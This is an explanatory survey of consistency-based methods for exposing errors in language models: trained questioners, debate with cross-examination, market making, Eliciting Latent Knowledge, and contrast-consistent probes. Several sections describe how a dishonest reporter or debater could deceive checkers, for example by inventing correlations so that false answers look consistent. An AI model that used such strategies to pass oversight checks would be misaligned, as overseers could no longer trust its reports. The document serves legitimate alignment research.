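# Training a questioner model to expose inconsistencies in another model's answers and judgements

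## How a questioner finds contradictions, and what a contradiction shows

A large language model's answers sometimes contradict each other. For example, it may answer that a bridge opened in 1894 but, when the question is reworded, answer that no bridge had been built there by 1905. Researchers look for such contradictions because they reveal errors even when nobody has the right answer to check against. People or a second model can write the probing questions, and developers can train that model to write better ones.

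The method has three roles. The questioner, usually a model but sometimes a plain search procedure, produces questions meant to expose a contradiction. The answerer is the model under test. The checker decides whether a set of answers is contradictory, and it can be a fixed rule, another model or a person.

### Once round the loop

In the bridge example, the questioner writes "Did the bridge open before 1900?" and "Was the site without a bridge in 1905?" The answerer gets each question in a separate conversation, so it can't adjust its second answer to match the first. If it answers yes to both, the checker flags a contradiction, because its rule is that both answers can't be yes. The questioner then receives a reward, for example 1 for a contradiction and 0 for consistent answers.

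Reinforcement learning uses those rewards to improve the questioner. Each output the model produces is scored, and training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Nobody has to write ideal questions for the model to copy. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes the same method used to elicit unwanted responses, such as working malware. One model writes a prompt, a target model responds, and a detector scores whether the response is unwanted. That score is the first model's reward. This loop would train a questioner if a checker for contradictions replaced the detector.

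Developers can leave the answerer unchanged and simply keep the list of its contradictions. They can also retrain the answerer on what the questioner found, which makes the process a form of adversarial training. In adversarial training, one process searches for inputs on which a model fails, developers train the model to do better on those inputs, and the search starts again on the changed model. It is not obvious what the answerer should learn to say instead when nobody knows which of its answers was right.

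*Hallucination-R1* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applied most of this loop to factual questions. Its questioner, a model with 3 billion parameters, rewrites a question that the answerer got right. A much larger model, DeepSeek-V3, serves as the checker. It judges whether the rewriting kept the meaning, then grades the new answer from 0 (correct) to 2 (badly wrong). The questioner gets no reward if the rewriting changes the meaning or the answerer still answers correctly. Otherwise the reward is 1, plus the grade, plus a bonus for differing from the other rewritings of the same question. Without that bonus, the questioner could settle into producing near copies. Training had to begin by rewarding only preserved meaning and variety, because an untrained questioner changes the meaning so often that rewards for exposing errors would have been too rare to learn from. The team later used the successful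 rewritings to fine-tune a separate answerer.

The grade compares the new answer with the known correct one, so this is not quite a search for contradictions. Where nobody knows the correct answer, a questioner could only compare the answerer's two replies with each other.

### Four kinds of inconsistency

The simplest way to find a contradiction is to ask the same question again. Language models usually choose each next word partly at random, so a model can say that a treaty took effect in 1987 on one run and in 1989 on the next. That is a real fault, but randomness explains only a small part of the inconsistency that better questions reveal. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 for probability forecasts, and often got answers more than 20 percentage points apart for differently worded versions of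 one question. When they repeated the identical wording instead, they found that randomness accounted for less than a fifth of those large gaps.

The remaining inconsistency is between paraphrases. One forecasting question asked whether Cavendish bananas would fall below half of the world's banana exports by 2035, and its paraphrase asked whether the Cavendish's contribution to those exports would drop under 50% before that year. A forecaster should give both the same number. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions with the random choice of words switched off. Average accuracy typically moved by no more than 5 points between wordings, because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others. But in the worst cases, 23% of questions switched between right and wrong, and 47% of paraphrase sets drew conflicting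 results. The counts are a little rough for the factual questions, because two different wrong answers counted as agreement, although declining to answer was a separate category.

When a model contradicts itself across logically related questions, no single answer looks odd. *IntrospectQA*, a Stanford student project by Srikanth and Wang, gives the example of a model that agrees a peahen is a female bird, agrees that female birds can lay eggs, and then denies that a peahen can lay eggs. Forecasts can also contradict each other. For example, the probability that women will hold more than half of the US Senate's seats in 2035 and the probability that they won't must add up to 1.

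The last kind appears when the question stays the same but its context changes. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, put an irrelevant sentence in front of a question. Before asking which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019, for example, they remarked that an artist might release an EP in any year of a career. This remark should not change the answer. A more troubling case is sycophancy, where a model's answer shifts towards an opinion the user has revealed. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that each conversation can look perfectly sensible by itself, and that the fault is visible only when several are compared. A check is fair only if the change in context leaves the correct answer the same. A doctor and a ten-year-old who ask about fever should get different replies, so it would be unfair to count that difference as a fault.

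### What follows from a contradiction

The method is attractive because the checker can find an error without knowing the answer. Fluri and colleagues set out the logic in general form. Suppose that whenever some questions stand in relation P, their true answers stand in relation Q. If the answerer's replies to such questions break Q, at least one of them is wrong.

Fluri and colleagues give the example of a 2023 forecast for the 2026 football World Cup. A model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning must also give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage, since no team can win the cup without doing so. This check doesn't require knowing Argentina's real chances, which nobody knew in 2023. The same reasoning applies to systems that outplay every human. A chess position without pawns or castling has the same value when the board is rotated by 90 degrees, but they found positions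 where the chess program Leela Chess Zero gave the two boards very different values. A beginner can see that the values should match, even though no grandmaster could confidently say what the right value is.

All of this depends on a sound rule and a competent checker. If the bridge in the earlier example opened in 1894 and collapsed in 1903, both yes answers are true and the questions are at fault. Such failures are common enough to matter. Before training, the questioner model that Yu and colleagues used kept the meaning in only about 65% of its paraphrases. Faghih and colleagues filtered their paraphrases strictly, but human annotators still agreed with the filter on only 92% to 98% of pairs, depending on the dataset. Checkers also make mistakes. In *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models* (2023), manual review confirmed only 74.2% to 83.8% of the contradictions that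 ChatGPT flagged in answers to factual questions, though a current model should do better.

Even a genuine contradiction does not show which answer is wrong. The model's estimate of Argentina's chance of winning may be too high, its estimate of the team's chance of surviving the group stage may be too low, or both may be off. When a question is reworded, either the original wording or the paraphrase may bring out the mistake. Taking the most common answer across several wordings did not reliably help in tests by Faghih and colleagues. Across their models and benchmarks, this majority vote scored between 4.7 points below and 3.8 points above the original wording, and it lowered accuracy more often than it raised it.

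Agreement between answers does not show that either is right. A forecaster that replies "50%" to every question passes the paraphrase, Senate and World Cup checks, but its forecasts are useless. Pres and colleagues raise a similar worry that training for consistency may make a model so cautious that it avoids contradicting itself by never committing to anything.

Models can also make the same mistake consistently. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) collected wrong answers that a model gave both in its single most likely reply and in all of 15 random samples. A detector that looks for disagreement between samples did about as well as chance on these errors, which is nearly guaranteed because the researchers had selected them for their lack of disagreement. More worryingly, in the 2024 model families they tested, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but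 the number of consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. If that pattern continues, comparing repeated samples will catch a shrinking share of a model's errors. A questioner that varies the question may catch some of the rest. A model that gives the same wrong answer to one question 15 times may still contradict it when asked a logically related question, though the paper did not test this.

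Stable answers are more likely to be right than unstable ones, though on some subjects only slightly. Wu and colleagues scored answers from 16 models by how little they changed when irrelevant context was added, then tested how well the score separated right answers from wrong ones. They used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUROC was 0.917 on simple arithmetic problems but only 0.597 on high-school statistics. Repeated sampling without the added context did slightly worse on both, at 0.861 and 0.577.

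### Why the search needs direction

As models improve, contradictions become rarer and random questions become a poor way to find them. Suppose 1 random question in 10,000 exposes a contradiction. Then 1,000 random questions have about a 9.5% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9999^1000). If a trained questioner exposes a contradiction with 1 question in 50, it needs about 50 questions on average to find one, and 149 give it a 95% chance of finding at least one. Random testing would need almost 30,000 questions for the same chance.

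A clean run of 1,000 random questions is weak evidence that a model has no contradictions, but decent evidence that they occur in under about 0.3% of questions like those in the test. The directed questioner's hit rate of 1 in 50 proves that contradictions exist, but doesn't show how often an ordinary user will run into one.

Measured gains from directed search are smaller than the invented factor of 200. For Leela, Fluri and colleagues replaced random positions with a genetic algorithm, which breeds new positions from those that have exposed the largest gaps so far. On a scale from −1 to 1, gaps above 0.5 appeared in 0.05% of random positions and in 0.2% to 0.5% of bred ones. Small gaps became less common, as one would expect from a search that rewards large ones. No model learned to ask questions in this experiment, so this result is evidence for directed search but not for trained questioners.

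Yu and colleagues trained such a questioner. They tested it with LLaMA-3.1-8B as the answerer on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. A single paraphrase from the untrained questioner made the answerer fail on 34.01% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, and training raised this to 55.06%. A paraphrase counted only if it kept the question's meaning, and training also raised the share that did from about 65% to 87%. Dividing the failure rates by these shares suggests that valid paraphrases caused failures roughly 53% of the time before training and 63% after, so more than half of the improvement came from asking valid questions. A skilled questioner is hardly needed when an untrained one can already make the answerer fail a third of the time. Skill starts to matter with answerers at least as strong as GPT-5, the strongest model in the study, which failed on only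 6.20% of the questions it had answered correctly, even against the trained questioner.

### Questioning judges, explanations and reporters

The same approach also works on judge models, which score or compare the outputs of other models, often to provide the reward for training those models. A judge contradicts itself if it prefers essay A to essay B, B to C, and C to A, or if its choice between two essays changes when they are shown in the opposite order. Its mistakes can spread to models trained on its scores.

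A questioner can also test a model's explanations. Suppose a model rejects a loan application and gives low income as the reason. The questioner raises the income, changes nothing else and resubmits the application. If the model still rejects it, the explanation was at best incomplete. Pres and colleagues treat this as a consistency check between a model's description of itself and its behaviour. They extend it to statements such as "I would refuse this request but not that one", which anyone can test by making both requests.

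The most ambitious goal is to train a model to report another model's latent knowledge. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagined an AI guarding a diamond. One model predicts what the security cameras will show, and a "reporter" answers questions about what that model has inferred, including whether the diamond is still there. They suggested comparing the reporter's answers on two nearly identical scenes, one with obvious tampering and one with hidden tampering. A reporter that mentions tampering only in the obvious scene may be repeating what a human viewer would conclude rather than what the predicting model has inferred. They also noted that a reporter might learn only to appear consistent, and theorists disagree about whether it could always do so undetected.

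*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a kind of reporter, a model trained to answer plain-language questions about another model's activations, which are the numbers it computes while processing text. In one test, the other model had learned to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The reporter named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that also read the model's internals. The researchers could grade these answers because they knew the secret words. If nobody knew a model's secrets, a questioner would have only the reporter's answers to work from.

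## Theoretical arguments about whether a dishonest model can pass every check

Theorists have asked whether a model that gives false answers could pass every check a questioner might try, and whether that would take more effort than answering honestly. They have proved theorems about idealised questioners, but they have mostly sketches and counterexamples for models that answer questions about the real world.

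### Two suspects who cannot confer

Police question suspects separately so that neither can fit their story to the other's. Two burglars who claim they spent the evening at a restaurant have probably agreed on which restaurant and when they left, but perhaps not on who paid or where each of them sat. If they had been there, they could answer from memory. A lone suspect can lie more easily than a pair, because he can invent each detail when asked and only has to remember what he has already said.

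Interactive proofs formalize this idea. A verifier with modest computing power questions a prover with unlimited computing power, then accepts or rejects the prover's claim. The verifier can choose its questions at random. Under a good set of rules, an honest prover can convince the verifier of any true claim, and a dishonest prover almost always fails to convince it of a false one.

Around 1990, complexity theorists worked out exactly which problems a verifier can check this way. With one prover, it can check all the problems in the class PSPACE and no others. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with unlimited time and memory that grows like a fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. With two provers who can't communicate, the verifier can check every problem in NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time (2ⁿ steps, for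 example), even if the solutions are exponentially long. Theorists write these results as IP = PSPACE for one prover and MIP = NEXP for multiple provers. NEXP contains PSPACE, and theorists expect it to be much larger.

A map puzzle shows why it helps to question two provers separately. The provers claim that three colours are enough to colour a map so that no two neighbouring countries match. A single prover asked about two neighbours can name two different colours even if no valid colouring exists. With two provers, the verifier asks each about one country. Half the time it asks both about the same country, and their colours must match. Otherwise it asks about neighbours, and their colours must differ. Neither prover can tell which test is under way, so they can be sure of passing only if both answer from the same valid colouring. If none exists, any colouring they agree on beforehand gives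 at least one pair of neighbours the same colour. On a map with 1,000 borders, the verifier then catches them in at least 1 round in 2,000 on average, and 6,000 rounds give it about a 95% chance of catching them.

The theorem also covers maps with exponentially many countries, where searching for one bad border would take far too long. Theorists solved this by making the provers encode their colouring with a lot of redundancy, so that a false claim causes disagreements in a large share of places. Language models don't encode their answers this way, so their contradictions may affect only a few questions.

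Christiano and colleagues use the two-prover result to explain why comparing a model's answers across many inputs might work. A single prover can always find the most convincing next reply in polynomial space. Two separated provers need one set of answers that stays consistent under every combination of questions, which generally can't be found even in exponential time. A model answering in two separate conversations is in the same position, even though both use the same weights, because the theorem lets the provers agree on any strategy beforehand.

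The analogy is imperfect. In the map puzzle, answers that always fit together prove that a valid colouring exists, but consistent answers about the world can still be false. If the two burglars ate at the restaurant a week earlier, they can describe that evening in perfect agreement even though they committed the burglary.

### Cross-examining a copy

In debate, two models argue for different answers and a less knowledgeable judge picks the winner. Earlier theoretical work had shown that, with perfect play, a judge with limited computing power could settle any question in PSPACE this way. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes tests in which people at OpenAI played the game with tricky physics problems, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. The researchers wanted judges to find the right answer more than 90%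 of the time after at most 10 minutes with the debate.

Early debates fell well short of that, because dishonest debaters dodged questions and changed the subject. Stricter rules forced each argument into short claims, but dishonest debaters could then exploit ambiguous wording. In a simple example, a dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The debater counts three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10", so 5 is counted twice. If the opponent disputes the second count, the debater says that the second range includes 5, but if the opponent objects that the ranges overlap, the debater says that it excludes 5.

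Barnes and colleagues dealt with this by letting debaters cross-examine earlier copies of each other. The system saves a copy of a debater when it makes a claim. The opponent can later ask that copy what the claim meant, perhaps 10 times, and show the judge any of the answers. The copy has not seen the later exchange, so it can't choose the meaning that is now convenient. In the primes example, the copy replies that "between 5 and 10" means greater than 5 and at most 10. The only prime in that range is 7, so the claim of two primes is false. If the debater later gives the other meaning, the opponent shows the judge both answers.

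They also argued that cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP. Suppose the dishonest debater claims a false result for a computation that takes 2ⁿ steps and uses so much memory that the judge can't read even one snapshot of it. In ordinary debate, the honest debater asks for the state halfway through, says which half contains the error, and repeats this until a single step remains. But the judge sees only vague summaries of each state, so the dishonest debater can keep changing what the summaries mean.

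With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask the earliest copy of its opponent for any bit of any snapshot. The copy's most common answers describe a complete computation, which must contain a false step because its result is false. The honest debater finds that step by repeatedly halving the computation, then shows the judge the few bits involved. If the dishonest debater now gives different values for those bits, the honest debater asks the earliest copy again and shows the judge the contradiction. The argument assumes that the two debaters are copies of one model, so the honest one can predict how its opponent's earlier copies will answer.

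People can't be copied, so Barnes and colleagues devised a version for teams of two people, which they had not yet tried. One partner leaves the room before the debate starts. If the opponents suspect that the remaining debater has changed the meaning of a claim, the absent partner reads the debate up to that claim and answers the same question as the remaining debater. The opponents win if they can tell which answer came from the partner who missed the later exchange.

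A debater trained under these rules would be similar to a questioner trained to expose contradictions, because exposing one is a way to win. But the debater's reward would still depend on persuading the judge. These experiments also used human debaters.

### Flaws that neither side can find

Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, explain how to build a dishonest argument that survives cross-examination. The debater picks a relevant sub-claim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the sub-claim supports the answer, then defends it with further sub-claims of the same kind. The resulting argument is long and almost entirely correct. If the answer is wrong, there is an error somewhere, but neither debater knows where. Questioning a copy of the debater doesn't help, because the copy doesn't know where the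 error is either, so it has no knowledge that would contradict the debater.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. The honest debater can prove it has factors without finding them. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above X. At least one of these claims is false, but if an opponent could always tell which one, they could find the factors by trying one X after another. Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular argument would fool a judge, who could learn to distrust arguments of that type. They were more worried that they could construct less obvious arguments of this kind for all the physics questions they had been studying.

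The theorems about PSPACE and NEXP don't address this problem because they assume debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters can only do polynomial-time computation, the judge can trust only claims in the much smaller class MA. Roughly, these are claims with a proof short enough for a randomised checker to read. The same limit applies to any trained questioner, because it can expose only the contradictions it can find.

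### Paying an adversary to change a prediction

Hubinger, in *AI safety via market making* (2020), proposed a different game, with a predictor and an adversary. The predictor estimates the probability that a person will eventually answer yes to a question. The adversary then earns a reward for how far its argument moves the prediction. This repeats until the prediction stops changing. Developers train the predictor to match what the person finally says after reading all the arguments, then discard the adversary and use the predictor to answer questions.

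The name comes from a comparison with betting markets. Suppose a share that pays $1 if the answer is yes costs 40 cents, and a trader has an argument that will raise the probability to 60%. A dollar buys 2.5 shares, which are worth $1.50 on average once the trader makes the argument public. If the argument would instead lower the probability to 20%, the trader can buy "no" shares at 60 cents and make an average profit of about 33 cents per dollar. Either way, the trader profits by moving the price. So if the price stays stable while traders are free to present arguments, there is probably no argument left that would change it.

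This game also has a form of cross-examination. Each argument comes with a saved copy of the adversary that wrote it, and the adversary can question that copy on its next turn. If it gets the copy to contradict itself, it can expose a lie from the previous round and earn a reward for swinging the prediction back. Hubinger hoped adversaries would learn that lies always get caught and so never change the final prediction.

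The adversary must maximize only the reward for its current turn. If it maximized its total reward across turns, it could split a good argument into many small pieces and collect a reward for each.

One reader of Hubinger's post objected that the game would be limited to NP, the class of problems with short, easily checked solutions, because the person has to reach the right answer from arguments they can check themselves. For example, a person who can add only two numbers at a time would need a very long list of arguments to add up a long list of numbers. Hubinger replied that the adversary could quote the predictor's own answers for each half of the list, so the person would only have to add those two answers. If the predictor is right about short lists, it will then be right about longer ones too.

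The objector replied that the predictor's answers could support each other in a circle. A predictor that outputs 2 + 5 = 8 can use this to justify 8 − 5 = 2, and use 8 − 5 = 2 to justify 2 + 5 = 8. The two answers are consistent, but both are wrong. Requiring every argument to rest on simpler cases prevents this. That is possible in arithmetic, but in other subjects it is often unclear which case is simpler. Later experiments found real models converging on wrong answers when trained to make their own answers agree.

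The objector also doubted that the predictions would ever settle. Suppose a person has to estimate how many coins in a large set landed heads, and the adversary can reveal them one at a time. The person counts each unseen coin as half a head, so each reveal moves the estimate by half a head. An adversary that reveals coins at random therefore keeps getting reward, but it would get none if the predictor already gave the true total. Hubinger answered that an adversary focused on its current turn would ignore how its habits affect the predictor. The objector was not convinced that training would produce such an adversary.

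### Telling people what they would have believed

Debate and market making both aim to get correct answers from a model. Christiano and colleagues asked what a reporter would look like if it learned to give convincing answers instead. In their example of a diamond in a vault, a model called the predictor forecasts what the cameras will show after each possible plan.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" contrasts two reporters. A direct translator puts what it finds in the predictor's internal state into human terms. A human simulator answers with what a person would believe after watching the predicted video. If a robber takes the diamond and leaves the camera showing a convincing fake, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator answers that it is safe.

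Ordinary training can't distinguish between the two reporters, because people can label only the cases they understand, and in those cases both reporters give the same answers. If people mislabel even a few cases, training favors the human simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes.

Christiano and colleagues therefore looked for a penalty that would apply to the human simulator but not to the direct translator. Because they assumed the worst case, they rejected any idea that had a plausible counterexample. Penalising complicated reporters fails if the predictor is so large that translating its internal state is more complicated than imitating a person. Penalising slow reporters can fail for a similar reason.

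Checking for inconsistency looked more promising. The human simulator handles each scene separately and gives the most convincing answer for it. If people choose the scenes to compare at random from an exponentially large set, a dishonest reporter can't predict which other scenes its answers will be checked against, so answering honestly might take the least work.

They sketched an algorithm that samples consistency checks and penalises the reporter for implausible results. They noted that random sampling would work but be inefficient, and that adversarial tests would be better. An adversarial sampler is in effect a questioner, though they left open how to build one.

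### The robber example

One of their examples shows how such a check could catch a human simulator even if nobody knows whether the diamond is safe. A robber will take the diamond unless the vault's system stops the theft. Across ordinary plans, the system has a 1% chance of stopping the robber and a 1% chance of tampering with the sensors so that nothing seems to have happened. The diamond therefore looks safe about 2% of the time.

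Some plans have an innocent-looking feature, X. For instance, they might repeatedly access one location in the computer's memory, which can corrupt neighbouring locations and eventually the camera feed. The predictor accounts for this and gives tampering a 49% chance when X is present. A person can notice X but doesn't see why it matters, and still gives tampering a 1% chance. So when X is present, the predictor gives the diamond about a 50% chance of looking safe, while a person would give it 2%.

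The human simulator combines the predictor's videos with the person's reasoning. Half the videos show a safe diamond, and a person watching one of these would think tampering and a successful defence equally likely, since each had a 1% chance to begin with. The human simulator therefore gives each a 25% chance overall. It rarely reports both, because either one is enough to explain the video. If the two were independent, the chance of both would be about 6% (25% of 25%), but Christiano and colleagues put it at 0.5%. Multiplying the person's own probabilities gives a figure closer to 0.25%, which is also far below 6%.

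| When X is present | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of tampering | 25% | 49% |
| Chance that the diamond is really safe | 25% | 1% |
| Chance of both | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Chance of both if the events were independent | about 6% | about 0.5% |

The direct translator's figures show no such pattern. A training process could therefore collect answers about X, tampering, the diamond's safety and its appearance across many scenes, and penalise a reporter whose answers make tampering and safety seem mutually exclusive. For other features, where a person would overestimate how often the diamond looks safe, the opposite correlation would reveal a dishonest reporter, and the process would penalise that instead.

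### How a bad reporter could pass

Christiano and colleagues then argued against their own proposal. Once training penalises inconsistency, a bad reporter has to give answers that survive whatever checks people can apply, rather than imitate a person exactly. They call this the "look consistent game". They suspect that some cheating strategy always exists, because otherwise consistency checks alone would be enough to determine the truth. In practice people also need other reasons to choose between consistent stories, such as a preference for simple explanations that have worked before.

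A reporter could cheat checks like the one in the robber example by starting with the human simulator's answers and adjusting them. It would search for a feature X of the current scene and two other properties that human reasoning would make suspiciously correlated. It would then change its answers about those two properties to push the correlation the other way, without changing its predictions about the video. It would repeat this for other properties until it had avoided enough of the penalty.

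In the robber example, a reporter could report a 29.3% chance of tampering, a 29.3% chance that the diamond is safe and an 8.6% chance of both. The two events look independent, since 29.3% of 29.3% is 8.6%. The three probabilities still imply a 50% chance that the diamond looks safe (29.3 + 29.3 − 8.6). This check would find nothing wrong, although the predictor's actual probability that the diamond is safe is 1%.

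A dishonest reporter can even score better than an honest one. Suppose the vault's system has the resources to stop the robber or tamper with the sensors, but not both. The two then tend not to happen together, and a direct translator that reports this looks slightly suspicious. A dishonest reporter can invent a correlation in the opposite direction and look less suspicious. Ideally the direct translator would get the lowest penalty, but Christiano and colleagues thought this would be hard to arrange because people's own beliefs contain systematic errors. They had "very little idea" whether that was fatal to the approach.

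A dishonest reporter could still need less compute than an honest one. To know which correlations to fake, it has to know where people make mistakes. Running the enormous predictor on many scenes would reveal these mistakes, but might take too much compute to make cheating worthwhile. A model of intermediate size could find many of the same mistakes with much less. Suppose the person's model of the world has size N, the intermediate model has size 2N and the predictor has size 10¹² × N, and that the compute needed to run a model, or translate from it, is proportional to its size. A million runs of the intermediate model would then take about 500,000 times less compute than a single translation from the full predictor, so training that favours reporters that use less compute would favour the dishonest one.

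Christiano and colleagues called this argument "very far from watertight". They had only sketched the cheat, so confirming that it works would require writing out both the checks and the cheating algorithm and showing that the reporter does well. They thought it quite possible that some consistency check gives the direct translator a large computational advantage. Even checks that a dishonest reporter can pass might be useful if they forced it to work out the honest answers as a step towards its own, because developers might be able to extract that step and use it alone.

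*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* expresses the most excitement about a vaguer idea, which is to examine why a reporter's answers agree. A direct translator's answers agree because they expose relationships that the predictor already represents, whereas a human simulator searches for stories that fit. If researchers could trace these reasons inside a model, a human simulator would be harder to hide, because its consistency would depend on what it expects the training process to check. However, the paper has no precise definition of a "reason".

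A later proposal, to reward reporters whose answers vary more, is open to a similar cheat. The proposal relies on the fact that the direct translator's answers depend on more of the predictor's state than the human simulator's do, because two videos can look identical when the real events differ. In a counterexample from Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a reporter uses the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the stories that a person would find believable. Its answers vary as much as required, but they still describe only what a person might believe.

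### Consistency doesn't single out knowledge

Some researchers have looked for a model's knowledge in its activations, using consistency in place of correct answers. Collin Burns and colleagues introduced the best-known method, contrast-consistent search. It writes out each yes-or-no question twice, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's activations for both versions. Then it trains a probe, a small classifier that turns activations into a number p between 0 and 1. Training minimises the sum of this quantity over all the questions:

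[p(yes version) − (1 − p(no version))]² + min{p(yes version), p(no version)}²

The left-hand term is zero if the two numbers add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The right-hand term discourages the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. Burns and colleagues hoped that few features of the activations other than the model's knowledge would give a low loss.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can get a perfect score by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe could give 1 to the yes version and 0 to the no version of every question that starts with a vowel, and do the reverse for all others. The two numbers always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so the loss is zero. Twenty questions can be labelled in 2²⁰ ways, or just over a million,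 and every labelling gets a perfect score even though only one is correct. The researchers also proved that, under a corrected version of the loss, for any probe and any other way of sorting the questions, there is a second probe that sorts them that way and has exactly the same loss as the first.

The proofs show that such probes exist, but not that training will find them or that the simple probes used in practice can represent them. So Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments, mainly with Chinchilla, a 2022 language model with 70 billion parameters. Their prompts asked whether film reviews were positive or negative. Half the prompts ended with the word "Banana" and the rest with "Shed". The probe's accuracy on the reviews dropped to 50%, no better than guessing, and in many of the 50 training runs it perfectly separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" ones.

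According to the discussion under a post by Farquhar and colleagues, the probe satisfies the consistency rule by learning a combination of words. It gives a high score to "positive" with "Banana" and to "negative" with "Shed", so the two versions of each question get opposite scores. A plain "Banana" detector would break the rule because it would give both versions the same score.

Another experiment more closely resembled the human simulator problem. The prompts described Alice, an expert on reviews whom everyone copies, and gave her a randomly chosen opinion on whether the review was positive or negative. The probes learned to detect Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. With a model trained to follow instructions, the prompts needed more emphatic wording about Alice to produce as clear an effect.

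These theorems cover a single rule about negation, and a questioner can apply many more. It could rule out the vowel labelling by rewording a question to start with a different letter. Farquhar and colleagues accept that their proofs might not cover a more specific consistency rule. But the beliefs of an imagined person can be just as coherent as the truth under rewording, negation and logical inference. Farquhar and colleagues expect powerful models to represent the beliefs of many people and other AI systems in much the same way as their own. The evidence for this is still limited. When the researchers tried to show the method reporting the mistaken beliefs that go with a political stance, they mostly got inaccurate and unstable classifiers. Most of the researchers still gave their hypothesis a probability of 90% to 95%, and one gave it 75%.

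They also doubt that an honest model would pass every check, because calculating fully consistent probabilities is so hard that even a very capable model will probably fail. If so, a strict checker will sometimes penalise honest answers, while a reporter trained to look consistent can concentrate on the questions it expects.

Farquhar and colleagues were more than 95% confident that contrast-consistent search was unlikely to contribute directly to alignment, and about 70% confident that the same was true of other methods that rely on consistency without correct answers. They disagreed with Burns and colleagues about whether there was any evidence that the method finds the model's own knowledge, since the beliefs of a simulated character could fit the same data. They said they would reconsider if someone showed that a model stores its own knowledge differently from the knowledge it attributes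 to others, or found an objective way to tell whether a method had recovered the model's own knowledge.

The problem persists in more recent tests. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tried contrast-consistent search and several alternatives on Llama 3.1 models. On political statements, most methods detected whether a statement leaned left or right instead of whether it was true, even though the prompt asked about truth. When the researchers mixed maths problems with political opinions that have no correct answer, some methods learned to distinguish maths from politics. Training a probe partly on easy questions with known answers sometimes helped, but no method did reliably well on all their tests. The researchers did not test richer consistency rules, or models that deliberately interfere with attempts to find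 out what they know.

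## Experiments that question a fixed model by prompting or search

Researchers can look for contradictions in a fixed model's answers by prompting an existing model to write questions or by running a search, without training a questioner for the task. These methods have exposed contradictions in small classifiers, chess engines and large language models. However, many of the questions are unfair, and the questioning itself causes some of the contradictions.

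### Contradictory explanations

In an early example, *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations* (2019), Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues tested an answerer that was a small neural network. It read a premise and a hypothesis, decided whether the premise implied or contradicted the hypothesis, and explained its decision in a sentence. They took an explanation the answerer had given and wrote opposites of it, by deleting a "not" or swapping one stock phrase for another. A second network, trained to do the task in reverse, then guessed a hypothesis that would lead the answerer to give one of those opposites. For a premise about a man snowboarding in midair, the answerer explained one decision with "Snowboarding is done outside" and another with "Snowboarding is not done outside".

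The checker counted a contradiction only if the new explanation matched one of the prepared opposites word for word. From 9,824 starting examples, the search found 540 distinct contradictory pairs. The researchers read 100 of them and judged 82 of the new hypotheses realistic. Most of the others repeated a word, as in "A kid is riding a helmet with a helmet on training". At that rate, about 443 of the pairs are usable, or 4.51% of the starting examples. The exact-match rule probably missed contradictions that were worded differently. Even so, the search did better than the researchers, who looked for contradictions by hand three times and found none.

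*Cross-Examiner* (Villa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) generates follow-up questions about the explanations of a language model, Flan-UL2. Its questioner breaks the original question and the explanation into short subject-verb-object statements. It picks out statements connected to the possible answers, and a language model turns these into yes-or-no questions. The questioner also predicts the reply that would fit the explanation. In one case, Flan-UL2 was asked which of two dinner guests was "giving". It explained that one guest was donating items for auction and was therefore giving, but then chose the other guest. The questioner asked whether donating items implies giving, and predicted a yes. The method can't detect the mismatch between Flan-UL2's explanation and its answer.

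Villa and colleagues asked people to rate the questions, but did not count how often Flan-UL2 contradicted itself. The best version of their questioner made 40 attempts to write a question, two for each of 20 explanations. It wrote a good question in 18 attempts (45%), meaning one that could expose a contradiction and came with the right expected answer. Another 10 questions were poor, and the remaining 12 attempts produced nothing usable. The best language model working alone wrote 23 good questions in 60 attempts (38.3%), a difference that could be due to chance. It rarely failed outright, but 27 of its questions could not have exposed a contradiction.

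The more structured method has a clearer advantage if a program discards the outright failures, which are easy to spot. Then 64% of its remaining questions are good, compared with 41% for the language model alone. But the researchers used the same 20 explanations to pick the best version of each method, so both figures are probably slightly too high.

### Cross-examining factual claims

*LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) had one model question another about a factual claim and then decide whether the claim was true. The questioner wrote a first batch of questions, read the replies and could ask several rounds of follow-ups. One claim was that Augustus was the first Roman emperor to wear a beard. The questioner asked whether emperors commonly wore beards and whether any record showed Augustus with one. The answerer said no to both, and the questioner rejected the claim. An examination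 took six or seven questions on average.

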